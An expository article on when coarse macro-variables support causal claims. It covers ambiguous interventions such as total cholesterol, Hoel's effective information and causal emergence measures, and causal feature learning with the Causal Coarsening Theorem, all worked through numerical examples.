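# When is a macro-variable causally valid? Effective information, causal feature learning and causal abstraction

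## When does a coarse description of a system name a cause?

A macro-variable is a quantity that groups many detailed states of a system into a few coarse ones. Temperature summarizes the motions of the particles in a gas, and total cholesterol summarizes the amounts of several kinds of particle in the blood. Gross domestic product, years of schooling and most of the causes that doctors, economists and governments talk about are also macro-variables. Some macro-variables support causal claims much better than others. Heating the air in a sealed room raises the pressure on the walls, whatever the individual particles are doing. Raising a person's total cholesterol may make heart disease more likely or less likely, depending on which kind of cholesterol goes up. Researchers develop theories of causal macro-variables to explain this difference, and to find good macro-variables where nobody knows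 them in advance.

### Causal models and coarse descriptions

Researchers usually state causal claims with a *structural causal model*, which has a set of variables, an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the outside influences that the model leaves unexplained. In one such model, air pressure varies for outside reasons, a barometer's reading equals the pressure plus some instrument error, and a storm becomes likely when the pressure is low.

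An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside, and is usually written do(x). *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines it as replacing that variable's equation with a constant and leaving all the other equations alone. Someone who holds the barometer's needle at "low" performs an intervention. The needle stops following the pressure, and the chance of a storm does not change. So P(storm | low reading), the frequency of storms on days when the needle reads low on its own, is high, while P(storm | do(low reading)) is the everyday rate. The reading and the storm are correlated because they share a cause, which statisticians call confounding.

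A *transition matrix* lists, for each state of a system, the probability of every possible next state. Suppose each hour's weather is dry, drizzle or downpour. The drizzle row might give a 0.5 chance that the next hour is dry, and the downpour row might give a 0.2 chance.

These three kinds of weather are *micro-states*, the states in the detailed description. A *coarse-graining* is a many-to-one map from micro-states to *macro-states*. One such map sends drizzle and downpour to "wet" and dry to "dry". A *macro-variable*, here wet-or-dry, is a variable whose value the micro-state determines.

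Drizzle is one way for an hour to be wet, not a cause of a wet hour a moment later. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, call this kind of link between the two levels constitutive and point out that it is asymmetric, because an intervention on the micro-variables fixes the macro-variable, but an intervention on the macro-variable may not fix the micro-variables. This makes the transition matrix for the coarse weather ambiguous. The chance of a dry hour after a wet one is 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the kind of wet hour.

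### The case of total cholesterol

The standard illustration comes from two philosophers, Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol sums high-density lipoprotein (HDL) and low-density lipoprotein (LDL). In their example, which they present as hypothetical, HDL prevents heart disease and LDL causes it. Each is either high or low, HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL, independently, in 40%. With their figures the population looks like this:

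| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Suppose someone with low total cholesterol has a 0.4 chance of heart disease. A drug that raises the total to medium by raising HDL cuts that chance to 0.1, while one that does so by raising LDL doubles it to 0.8. "Raise total cholesterol to medium" is therefore an *ambiguous intervention*, meaning that its effect depends on which micro-state realises it.

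If someone asks for the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium, Spirtes and Scheines would accept as an answer the whole range of possible effects, an average under stated guesses about how the intervention will work, or "can't tell". They would reject a single number without a warning, which is what a randomised trial yields. If the trial's drug works through LDL, the trial gives 0.8, and nothing in its data shows that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have given 0.1. Randomisation doesn't solve this problem because it protects against confounding, and there is no confounding between cholesterol and heart disease in this example.

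The ambiguity disappears if the figures are changed slightly, so that the chance of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, regardless of its make-up. Both routes to a medium total then give 0.3, and total cholesterol can serve as a cause of heart disease. It still fails for other outcomes, such as an illness in the same example that depends on HDL alone. The chance of that illness is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so a medium total could mean either figure. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Zili Dong (2022) concludes more generally that an intervention is well defined only relative to a chosen effect.

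How often do macro-variables behave like the first version of the example? A little algebra suggests that most sums do. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, study a treatment A that is a weighted sum of components, each with its own linear effect on an outcome. With two components and equal weights, A = A₁ + A₂, and a unit of A₁ adds β₁ to the outcome while a unit of A₂ adds β₂. An intervention that raises A by one unit must move the components by some amounts d₁ and d₂ with d₁ + d₂ = 1, and its effect is

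β₁d₁ + β₂d₂.

Suppose A is the sum of two components whose effects on the outcome are β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2. Raising A by one unit adds 1 to the outcome if only the first component changes, 2 if only the second changes, and nothing if the first rises by two units while the second falls by one. The effect is the same for every such split only when β₁ = β₂ or, if A is a weighted sum, when each component's effect is proportional to its weight. For total years of schooling and wages, this would mean that an extra year of kindergarten raises wages as much as an extra year of high school.

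Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, treat unequal effects as the generic case. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) adds that everyday causal talk is often about macro-variables whose effects depend heavily on how someone intervenes on them. This seems right for sums of unlike things, but some of these variables may still be useful. Dong would tolerate modest ambiguity in a variable that is easy to measure and covers many cases, and effects ranging only from 0.29 to 0.31 would not be a practical problem.

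### Why this is not variation between patients

In the cholesterol example, the intervention can have two different effects on the same patient, depending on how the doctor carries it out. This differs from the familiar case of a treatment that works differently in different people. A painkiller may help one patient and do nothing for another because of their age or genes, but it has only one effect on a given patient in given circumstances. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) describes the variation in cases like the cholesterol example as "not across individuals, but within the same individual". For example, one more year of university may mean that a student takes a five-year engineering degree instead of a four-year economics degree, in which case the "effect of a year" includes the difference between the degrees.

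The remedies differ too. When background factors cause the variation, a researcher can study patients who are alike in those factors and still intervene on the original variable. Dong shows that the same approach fails for an aggregate. Changing total cholesterol while holding HDL fixed is an intervention on LDL, so it replaces total cholesterol with a different variable instead of making it more precise.

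Data can look the same whether groups respond differently to a treatment or receive different versions of it. *Effect or Treatment Heterogeneity?* (2021) gives a toy example in which one version of a treatment lowers everybody's outcome by 1 and the other raises it by 1. Two groups respond identically to each version, but a quarter of those treated in the first group get the harmful version, compared with three quarters in the second. An analyst who records only "treated" or "untreated" finds an average effect of +0.5 in the first group and −0.5 in the second, and will probably conclude that the groups respond in opposite ways.

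Aggregation can reverse the sign of an effect. Caetano and colleagues study children's "enrichment activities", a total that includes homework, music lessons and sport. Suppose homework adds 10 points to a skill score, music adds 2 and sport adds 3. A child who does only homework gains 10 points from one activity, while a child who does music and sport gains 5 points from two. Every activity helps, but going from one activity to two appears to hurt because this comparison also replaces homework with music and sport. In the study's data, comparisons involving such swaps carried at least 30 to 40% of the weight in some of the aggregate effects, and estimates that excluded them were roughly twice as large. Assigning the activities at random would not have removed the problem.

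### Why good prediction is not enough

Choosing the grouping that predicts the outcome best, or best for its size, does not guarantee a causally valid variable, as total cholesterol shows. In the first version of the example, the rate of heart disease is 0.48 overall and 0.61 among people with a medium total. The variable is informative, and it compresses four micro-states into three. A doctor who learns that a patient's total is medium should raise the estimate of risk.

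But neither way of setting the total to medium produces 0.61. That figure is an average over people with a medium total, 73% of whom have the dangerous combination. An intervention would reproduce it only by creating the two combinations in their existing proportions. Zhu and colleagues call this a natural intervention. It is coherent, but few drugs or diets will happen to produce those proportions.

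Confounding is a second reason for caution. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, imagine a mouse gene with four positions, each mutated or not, and a researcher who wants to sort the 16 combinations into a few groups that matter for body mass. Laboratory strains are heavier than wild-derived strains and carry different mutations. A mutation common in wild-derived mice will therefore predict low body mass even if editing it into a laboratory mouse would not change that mouse's mass.

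A well-known method for such problems, the information bottleneck, walks straight into this trap. It looks for a summary T of the detailed variable X that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(Y;T),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reveals about another, and β sets the price of compression against prediction of the outcome Y. Nothing in the formula separates what X does to Y from what merely accompanies it. Nor does it always help to press harder on compression. *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (2026) describes a linear system in which the weighted sum that predicts best and the weighted sum that compresses best point in practically the same direction, about 43.7 degrees in both cases, and that direction is not the causal one. This is a single construction, so it does not show how common the coincidence is. It does show that no setting of β is a safeguard.

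Several groupings may also predict well at once. In a toy example from Eberhardt's talk *Causal Macro Variables*, images contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, and each bar predicts a certain behaviour in whoever sees the image. Only the horizontal bar causes the behaviour. Grouping the images by the vertical bar therefore predicts the behaviour fairly well, but adding or removing that bar would not change it.

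### Scoring a level or testing it

So a theory needs a method for choosing among groupings, and the method has to refer to interventions. A system with eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, notes that most groupings describe a system's workings badly, as a random lumping of a computer's logic gates would. The proposed methods fall into two families.

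The first approach gives every level of description a score and picks the highest. Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced the best-known score, effective information, in 2013. It measures how much a system's present state reveals about its next one when an experimenter sets the present state uniformly at random. When a coarse level scores higher than the detailed one, they call this causal emergence, as *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes. Computing the score for a coarse level requires a transition matrix for that level, so they need to define an intervention on a macro-state. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), Hoel defines it as an average over the micro-interventions that the macro-state covers. In the weather example, the chance of a dry hour after a wet one becomes the average of 0.5 and 0.2, which is 0.35. This definition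 gives every grouping a complete matrix, so every grouping can be scored and compared.

The other family sets a condition that a grouping must meet. Chalupka and colleagues group two micro-states together only if interventions that produce them have the same effects. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, compares two whole causal models by checking whether intervening in the detailed one and then coarse-graining gives the same result as coarse-graining first and then intervening. Beckers and Halpern tighten that requirement and warn against replacing X, Y and Z by their sum when different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. By this standard, drizzle and downpour stay separate because 0.5 differs from 0.2, and total cholesterol fails as a cause of heart disease in the first version of the example but passes in the second.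 *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) derives an error measure from the consistency requirement to judge how far a coarse model is from being a safe substitute for the detailed one.

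## How does an information-maximising theory choose the best level?

Tononi and Sporns introduced effective information (EI) in 2003 to measure the influence of one part of a system on another. In 2013, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi applied it to whole systems and used it to compare groupings. Hoel's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, reprints the 2013 paper with its derivations.

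### Effective information and its two parts

The measure is built from entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy H, in bits, is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all outcomes. Entropy is 0 bits when one outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin toss, and log₂ n bits when n outcomes are equally likely.

Take a system with n states and an experimenter who sets it to one of them at random, each with probability 1/n. Someone who does not know which state the experimenter chose has to predict the next state from the average of all the rows in the transition matrix. Someone who does know can use that state's own row. EI is the average reduction in uncertainty that this knowledge brings:

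EI = H(average row) − average of H(row).

The probabilities are equal by design. *When the map is better than the territory* explains why with the example of a light switch. How often people use the switch does not affect its causal connection to the bulb, so the score should not depend on it.

EI can fall short of its maximum, log₂ n, in two ways, and a line of algebra separates them. Subtract each of the two entropies from log₂ n and divide by log₂ n:

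determinism = 1 − (average of H(row)) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(average row) / log₂ n

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy).

Determinism is 1 when every state has only one possible successor, and 0 when every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy is high when different states lead to the same successors, which makes it hard to infer the starting state from the outcome. Effectiveness is determinism minus degeneracy. If four states follow one another in a fixed cycle, effectiveness is 1 and EI is 2 bits. If each of the four is equally likely to lead to any of them, EI is 0. EI is also 0 if all four lead to state 1, because determinism and degeneracy are then both 1 and cancel out.

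The factor log₂ n favours descriptions with more states. A switch with two positions that controls a bulb has an EI of 1 bit, while a dial with 256 positions that controls 256 levels of brightness has 8 bits, although both work perfectly. A coarse description has fewer states, so it can have a higher EI than a detailed one only if it is more effective.

### Building and scoring a coarse level

To score a grouping, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi first build its transition matrix by averaging over micro-states, as in the weather example:

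P(B | do(A)) = average, over each micro-state i in A, of the chance that i moves into B.

They then compute EI for this smaller matrix, this time assuming that the experimenter is equally likely to set each macro-state. They repeat this for every permitted grouping and keep the one with the highest EI. If that grouping is coarser than the micro level, its EI minus the micro level's EI is the amount of causal emergence. If no coarser level has a higher EI than the micro level, they call this causal reduction.

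One of their examples has four noisy AND gates, logic elements that tend to switch on when both inputs are on. The gates have 16 joint states and an EI of 1.15 bits out of a possible 4. The best grouping combines the gates into two pairs and calls a pair "on" only if both gates are on. This leaves four macro-states, with an EI of 1.55 bits out of a possible 2. Effectiveness rises from 0.29 to 0.78, which adds 0.97 bits, while having fewer states subtracts 0.57, for a net gain of 0.40 bits. About nine-tenths of the improvement in effectiveness comes from less noise and the rest from less degeneracy.

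In other systems, the micro level scores highest. In a circuit of nine reliable logic gates that together perform one simple operation, the gates score 7.43 bits and the operation as a whole scores 2 bits. A level with m states can never score more than log₂ m bits, which sometimes rules out emergence without a search. For example, no two-state description can outscore a micro level that scores more than 1 bit.

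Time steps can also be grouped. In another example from the 2013 paper, two elements respond to bursts of two spikes with bursts of their own. EI is 0.16 bits over a single time step, which is too short to contain a burst. It is 1.38 bits over two steps, and grouping each pair of steps into a single macro-step raises it to 2 bits.

An exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as a system grows. Two binary elements need 5 computations of EI, three need 27 and four need 180. Instead of searching every grouping of a neuron-like system with 2¹⁸ micro-states, the three researchers assumed that the best one would resemble the best groupings in their smaller examples.

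### A four-state example

*When the map is better than the territory* uses a system small enough to work through by hand. States 1, 2 and 3 each move to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3, and state 4 always stays where it is:

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average row is 1/4 in every column, so its entropy is 2 bits. The first three rows each have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and the last has zero entropy, so the mean entropy of the four rows is 1.189 bits. EI is therefore 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

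Now group states 1, 2 and 3 together. The trio always leads to the trio and state 4 always leads to state 4, so the macro matrix has two states that each stay put. EI is 1 bit, the highest score among the 15 possible groupings. A few of the others are useful for comparison:

| Grouping | States | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 4 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.811 |
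| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 3 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.918 |
| {1,2,3}, {4} | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {1,4}, {2,3} | 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.082 |

The last grouping scores badly because it combines state 4 with state 1, which behaves quite differently. State 1 moves into {1,4} with probability 1/3 and state 4 does so with certainty, so the macro matrix contains the average of these probabilities, 2/3. The score falls because 2/3 is an uncertain prediction. The calculation does not account for the ambiguity of the intervention "set the system to {1,4}".

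### How a summary can score higher than what it summarises

The micro-states in this example fully determine the macro-states, a relation philosophers call supervenience. In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel stresses that the theory keeps supervenience and involves nothing "spooky". That leaves the question of where the extra 0.189 bits come from.

Merging states 1, 2 and 3 loses no information about the future, because the system's next state does not depend on which of the three it was in. This explains why the macro level need not score lower, but not why it scores higher.

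The choice of level also depends on the interventions. In the first three rows of the second table, the next state shows only whether the experimenter chose state 4 or something in the trio, and EI is the entropy of that two-way outcome. At the micro level, the experimenter chooses state 4 in one trial out of four, which gives 0.811 bits. With three states, the proportion is one in three, which gives 0.918 bits. With two, it is one in two, which gives 1 bit.

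Changing the probabilities confirms this. If the macro experiment keeps the micro proportions, choosing the trio three-quarters of the time, the coarse description scores 0.811 bits and has no advantage. If the micro experiment instead chooses state 4 half the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time, the detailed description also scores 1 bit. The whole gain in this example therefore comes from using a uniform distribution over macro-states, which is not uniform over micro-states. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi acknowledge that this change allows the macro score to exceed the micro score, and they regard it as the fair way to treat each level's alternatives.

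The computer scientist Aaronson disputes this in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, arguing that the macro distribution should follow from the micro one. Comolatti and Hoel (2025) reply in *Consilience in Causation* that causal emergence also appears under more than a dozen other measures of causation and under varied assumptions.

Grouping states can raise EI even without noise. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 move to state 1 with certainty, while state 4 still remains in state 4. Determinism is now 1, but degeneracy is 0.594 because three states share a successor. EI is again 0.811 bits, and the same grouping raises it to 1 bit.

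The size of the gain depends on how finely the micro level divides states that behave alike. If seven interchangeable states replace the trio, the micro score drops to about 0.54 bits. With a thousand, it drops to about 0.01 bits, while the two-state description still scores 1 bit. Someone could therefore produce nearly a full bit of "emergence" just by drawing more distinctions that make no difference to what happens next.

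### Grouping as an error-correcting code

In 2017 Hoel proposed an explanation from communication theory. A noisy telephone line or radio link is a channel, which turns each input into an output with certain probabilities, and a table of those probabilities looks just like a transition matrix. Claude Shannon showed that the information a channel carries depends on how often the sender uses each input. The channel's capacity is the most it can carry under any choice of input frequencies:

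C = maximum, over input distributions, of I(input; output).

*When the map is better than the territory* treats interventions as inputs and their effects as outputs. Suppose a sender using the four-state system as a channel assigns a two-bit message to each state: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The sender puts in 2 bits per step, but noise destroys 1.19 of them, leaving 0.81. If the sender instead uses any state in the trio to mean 0 and state 4 to mean 1, each step carries only 1 bit, but it always arrives correctly. The first scheme sends a 12-bit message in six steps, probably with errors, while the second takes 12 steps and makes no errors.

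On this view, a coarse-graining is a code that, like an error-correcting code, uses fewer distinct signals and makes each one reliable. Hoel defines a system's *causal capacity*, by analogy with channel capacity (C), as the highest effective information (EI) that any permitted model of the system can have.

The analogy explains why fewer states can mean more transmitted information, but it has limits. Causal capacity can be lower than channel capacity, because a sender may use any input frequencies, while a modeller can use only those that some permitted model produces. The gap narrows as the modeller gains freedom to fix some parts of the system, hide others or leave states out. In one of the paper's examples, six of eight states jump completely at random and the other two stay put. Leaving out the six raises EI from 0.63 bits to 1. A sender benefits from avoiding unreliable signals in this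 way, but it is less obviously good for someone who wants to understand the system, since the better-scoring model omits three-quarters of its states.

A channel's capacity also doesn't depend on the code the sender uses. The detailed matrix of the four-state channel already has a capacity of 1 bit, which a sender can reach by using only states 1 and 4, without grouping any states. The analogy therefore supports the claim that some coarse descriptions use a system efficiently, but not the stronger claim that they have causal power the micro level lacks.

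Another problem is that a communication channel has a sender who chooses its inputs, but a gas or a brain usually does not. Hoel answers that an experimenter's interventions reveal a causal structure that already exists, and that some systems may naturally receive regular patterns of input that suit a particular level.

Finally, in some systems no grouping can improve on the micro level. If every state has exactly one successor and no two states share a successor, the micro level already has the maximum effectiveness of 1. If fundamental physics were like this, a complete description of an isolated system would show no causal emergence. Hoel considers it an open question whether physics is like this, and points out that real systems are exposed to outside noise and that scientists rarely have access to the lowest level. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a tool, but it implies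 that some of the emergence people measure may reflect where they drew the system's boundary.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

The 2013 theory gives the causal role only to the level with the highest EI. This reverses a familiar argument in philosophy, which holds that micro-level causes already account for every effect, so adding macro-level causes would count the same causation twice. The theory keeps the ban on double counting, but when a macro level has the highest EI, that level excludes the micro level. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, the published version of *Causal Emergence 2.0*, calls this result counterintuitive and replaces the 2013 theory with one in which several levels can contribute.

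The new version starts from two properties of a single transition from a cause c to an effect e:

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | some other cause than c).

In the four-state example, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/3, so its sufficiency for state 2 is 1/3. If the experimenter chooses evenly among the other three states, state 2 follows with probability 2/9, so the necessity of state 1 is 7/9. For state 4 leading to itself, both values are 1. Averaged over all transitions, sufficiency is 0.50 and necessity is 0.83. Hoel adds the two averages and subtracts 1 to get a score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.33 for the four separate states and 1 for the grouping {1,2,3}, {4}.

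Determinism and degeneracy generalise these two properties to whole distributions of effects. Hoel's main calculations use them, with specificity defined as 1 − degeneracy:

score = determinism + specificity − 1 = determinism − degeneracy.

This is the old effectiveness, no longer multiplied by log₂ n, so coarse levels are no longer penalised for having fewer states. Suppose eight states fall into two groups of four, and each state moves with equal probability to any member of its own group. EI is 1 bit both before and after grouping, so there is no emergence under the 2013 theory, but the new score rises from 0.33 to 1.

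With the factor removed, the new score is 1 for both the switch and the dial. In 2017 Hoel had used these two examples to argue that a measure of causation must take the number of states into account, because sufficiency and necessity alone would not distinguish them. Hoel allows analysts to put the factor back if they want a single best level, and breaks ties between equally good levels in favour of the more detailed one.

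Instead of comparing each level only with the micro level, the new theory follows a path from micro to macro on which every step merges some existing groups. Each step's gain in score is the causal contribution of the level it reaches. For the four-state example, one such path is

{1}, {2}, {3}, {4} → {1,2}, {3}, {4} → {1,2,3}, {4},

with scores of 0.41, 0.58 and 1. The intermediate level contributes 0.17 and the final one 0.42. To choose a path in general, Hoel discards groupings that fail a check of dynamical consistency, finds the highest-scoring one that remains and takes the longest route to it.

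The main demonstration has eight states, numbered 0 to 7, of which the last four have identical rows. The micro level scores 0.66. The score rises with each merge of those four states and reaches 1 when they form a single macro-state that always leads to itself. The total gain is 0.33, and further merging adds nothing. In one matrix consistent with this, states 0 to 3 each lead to themselves, and states 4 to 7 each lead to any of those four with equal probability. Its scores along the path are 0.67, 0.76, 0.87 and 1, so the three merges contribute 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13.

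Hoel then measures how evenly the gains are spread along a path. Each gain is divided by the total to give its share, and *emergent complexity* is the entropy of these shares. It is 0 if one step supplies the whole gain and log₂ L if L steps supply equal amounts. Hoel compares two eight-state systems that both end in two groups of four. In the first, the members of each group behave identically, the largest gain comes at the last step, and emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one member of each group behaves differently from the other three, which gives the system some intermediate structure. The largest gain comes earlier on the path, and emergent complexity is 2.56 bits.

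The measure distinguishes those two systems, but a high value is weak evidence of real intermediate levels. In the matrix with four states that move at random among themselves, the only natural grouping puts all four together. Yet the gains of 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13 give an emergent complexity of 1.57 bits, almost the maximum of 1.585 for three steps. The value is high because the path must merge the states one at a time and each merge adds part of the total gain, even though merging 4 with 5 first is no better than merging 4 with 6.

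### Scoring every path at once

Hoel acknowledges that relying on a single path is a limitation. Jansma and Hoel (2025) remove it in *Engineering Emergence* by considering all the paths together. They compare each grouping with every finer grouping that could be merged into it, and credit it only with its gain over the best of them. The groupings with a positive gain form the system's *emergent hierarchy*.

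In the four-state example, the three ways of pairing two members of the trio now receive equal credit, 0.17 each, and {1,2,3}, {4} still receives 0.42. With the micro level's 0.41, the credits now add up to 1.35, although no level can score more than 1. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that their gains generally do not sum to the maximum, so the figures are better read as a ranking of levels than as shares of a fixed amount of causation.

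The method picks out sensible structure in small systems. One five-state system has a source, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks where the system ends up. Only five of the 52 possible groupings make a positive contribution, and the grouping that separates source, cycle and sinks contributes the most. Other systems are "top-heavy", with most of the gain at very coarse levels, or "bottom-heavy", with most of it near the micro level.

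To see what produces these patterns, the two researchers grew networks of 40 nodes, treating each node as a state and each link as a possible transition. New nodes preferred to attach to nodes that already had many links, and a parameter α set the strength of this preference. The systems were bottom-heavy when the preference was weak and top-heavy when it was strong. Complexity here combines how evenly the gains spread across levels with how much they differ within a level. It peaked around α = 1, the value that produces "scale-free" networks, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. The result is only suggestive, since it rests on five networks for each value of α and one way of growing them.

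They also designed systems with only one contributing macro level. Their building block is a cycle in which each state stays put with probability 0.2 and moves to the next with probability 0.8. Merging part of the cycle brings no gain, but merging all of it produces a macro-state that always leads to itself. Some of these systems have 877 possible groupings, but only one, a coarse one, contributes.

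*Engineering Emergence* keeps dynamically inconsistent groupings, which the earlier work discarded. Jansma and Hoel report that applying the consistency check made no significant difference to their results, but they do not show the data.

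## How does causal feature learning build macro-variables from data?

Causal feature learning (CFL) merges micro-states only when interventions that produce them have the same effects. In the four-state example, states 1, 2 and 3 have identical rows in the transition matrix, so CFL merges them, giving the same grouping as effective information. The two methods produce different groupings for other systems, and Eberhardt and Lee have criticised causal emergence for allowing ambiguous interventions in those cases.

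CFL's rule is hard to apply because a system may have far too many micro-states to test. A 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) showed how observational data can cut the number of experiments to a handful.

### Two partitions of the same images

The main example uses images that can contain horizontal and vertical bars. Two hidden events, H₁ and H₂, each happen with probability 1/2. H₁ puts a vertical bar somewhere in the image, and H₂ puts in a horizontal one. The behaviour T could be whether a neuron fires when someone sees the image. The horizontal bar makes firing more likely. H₁ does too, but not through the image. The vertical bar has no effect on firing, although in nature it appears exactly when H₁ has happened.

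With the probabilities that Eberhardt gives, the four kinds of image compare as follows:

| Bars in the image | Share of images | Chance of firing when the image occurs naturally | Chance of firing when an experimenter produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| vertical only | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| horizontal only | 1/4 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| both | 1/4 | 1 | 5/6 |

The last two columns differ only in how they weight the hidden cause. For an image i and hidden states h,

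P(T | i) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(h | i)

P(T | do(i)) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(h).

An image with just a horizontal bar occurs naturally only when H₁ has not happened, and the chance of firing is then 2/3. If an experimenter shows the same image at arbitrary times, H₁ will have happened half the time. The chance of firing is 1 when H₁ has happened, so the average chance of firing in the experiment is 5/6.

The *observational partition* groups images with equal P(T | i), which gives four classes here. The *causal partition* groups images with equal P(T | do(i)), which gives two classes, one with a horizontal bar and one without. Chalupka and colleagues define the macro-variable C as the label of an image's causal class. They also define a *spurious correlate* S, which separates the observational classes inside each causal class. Here, S indicates whether the image has a vertical bar.

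C and S together predict the behaviour as well as the whole image does, and no other variable with that property has lower entropy. In this example the pair has 2 bits of entropy, of which C accounts for 1. But C and S do not always separate the causal effect from the confounding. If an image can only be all black or all white and a hidden cause affects both the image and the behaviour, the causal and observational partitions may be identical. S then carries no information, yet the natural frequencies still differ from the experimental ones, so a researcher who has found the right macro-variable may still need an experiment to learn how large its effect is.

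An intervention on C must also leave S unchanged. Adding a horizontal bar counts as an intervention on C only if the vertical bar stays the same. Changing C without changing S can be hard or impossible when both variables depend on the same pixels, for example when C is the average brightness of an image and S is the presence of some shape.

The cholesterol example has no confounding, so the two partitions coincide. Both have four classes in the first version and three in the second, one for each value of total cholesterol.

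### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the bar example, every observational class lies inside a single causal class, so the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. The Causal Coarsening Theorem addresses how generally this holds. It assumes that the image I, the behaviour T and the hidden cause H each have finitely many values, and that T does not influence I. H may influence both I and T, and I may influence T.

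A *confounding partition* groups two images if they are equally probable under each value of H. For any fixed causal partition and confounding partition of the images, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational partition in all joint distributions P(T, H, I) with those two partitions, except a set of Lebesgue measure zero. This is the 2017 version of the theorem, which *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) restates. It corrects an error in the 2014 version, which fixed the observational partition instead.

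A set of models has measure zero if it takes up no volume in the space of possible models, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. Each model is a list of probabilities, so it corresponds to a point in this space, which has one dimension per free probability. Models in a measure-zero set exist, but a point picked at random has no chance of being one of them.

The proof turns a failure of the theorem into an equation. Bayes' rule gives

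P(T | i) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(i | h) P(h) / Σₕ P(i | h) P(h).

The theorem fails for two images, i and j, if they have different effects under intervention but P(T | i) = P(T | j). Multiplying out the denominators turns this equality into a polynomial equation in the model's probabilities. Some models do not satisfy the equation, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions for all pairs together also have zero volume.

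Chalupka and colleagues give numerical examples of such exceptions, and the bars can easily provide another. If H₁ and the horizontal bar each add exactly 0.5 to the chance of firing, then in nature that chance is 0.5 both for images with only a vertical bar and for images with only a horizontal bar, so the observational partition merges them. Under intervention, the chance is 0.25 for images with only a vertical bar and 0.75 for images with only a horizontal bar.

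An exact tie like this would be a strange coincidence, but a near tie would not. If H₁ adds 0.49 and the horizontal bar adds 0.51, the theorem's conclusion holds. But the natural chances are then 0.49 and 0.51, and a researcher would need roughly 10,000 images of each kind to tell those chances apart reliably. With less data, the two kinds would probably end up in one class even though their effects differ by 0.51. The theorem covers only exact probabilities, not estimates from a sample.

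The theorem also assumes that there is a macro-variable to find. Two micro-states picked at random will almost never have exactly the same effect. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, acknowledge that non-trivial macro-variables are therefore a measure-zero event under a strict reading of the definition. The theorem sets this problem aside by fixing a causal partition at the start, so it applies to a world in which many micro-states already share their effects.

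### From observations to a few experiments

When the theorem's conclusion holds, a researcher can find the causal partition in four steps:

1. Estimate P(T | i) for the observed micro-states, usually with a neural network.
2. Cluster the micro-states with similar estimates. Each cluster stands for one observational class.
3. Choose one micro-state from each class, produce it experimentally many times, and record how often the behaviour follows.
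4. Merge the classes whose experimental results agree.

Four experiments are enough for the bar images, whatever the image size. The results are 1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 5/6, so the distinction based on the vertical bar disappears and the one based on the horizontal bar remains. Causal feature learning thus uses observations to find candidate distinctions and experiments to remove those that make no causal difference.

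This approach reduces the number of experiments only if there are few observational classes. If every image had a different natural chance of firing, the theorem would still hold, but the researcher would need one experiment per image. Clustering can also group images that have nearly the same natural chance of firing but different effects, so testing several images from each class would be a sensible precaution.

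After the merging step, Chalupka and colleagues train a neural network to predict the causal class of new images. To alter an image, they search for the closest image that the network assigns to a different causal class. They then run an experiment to check whether the alteration changes the behaviour, and add the result to the training data for the next round.

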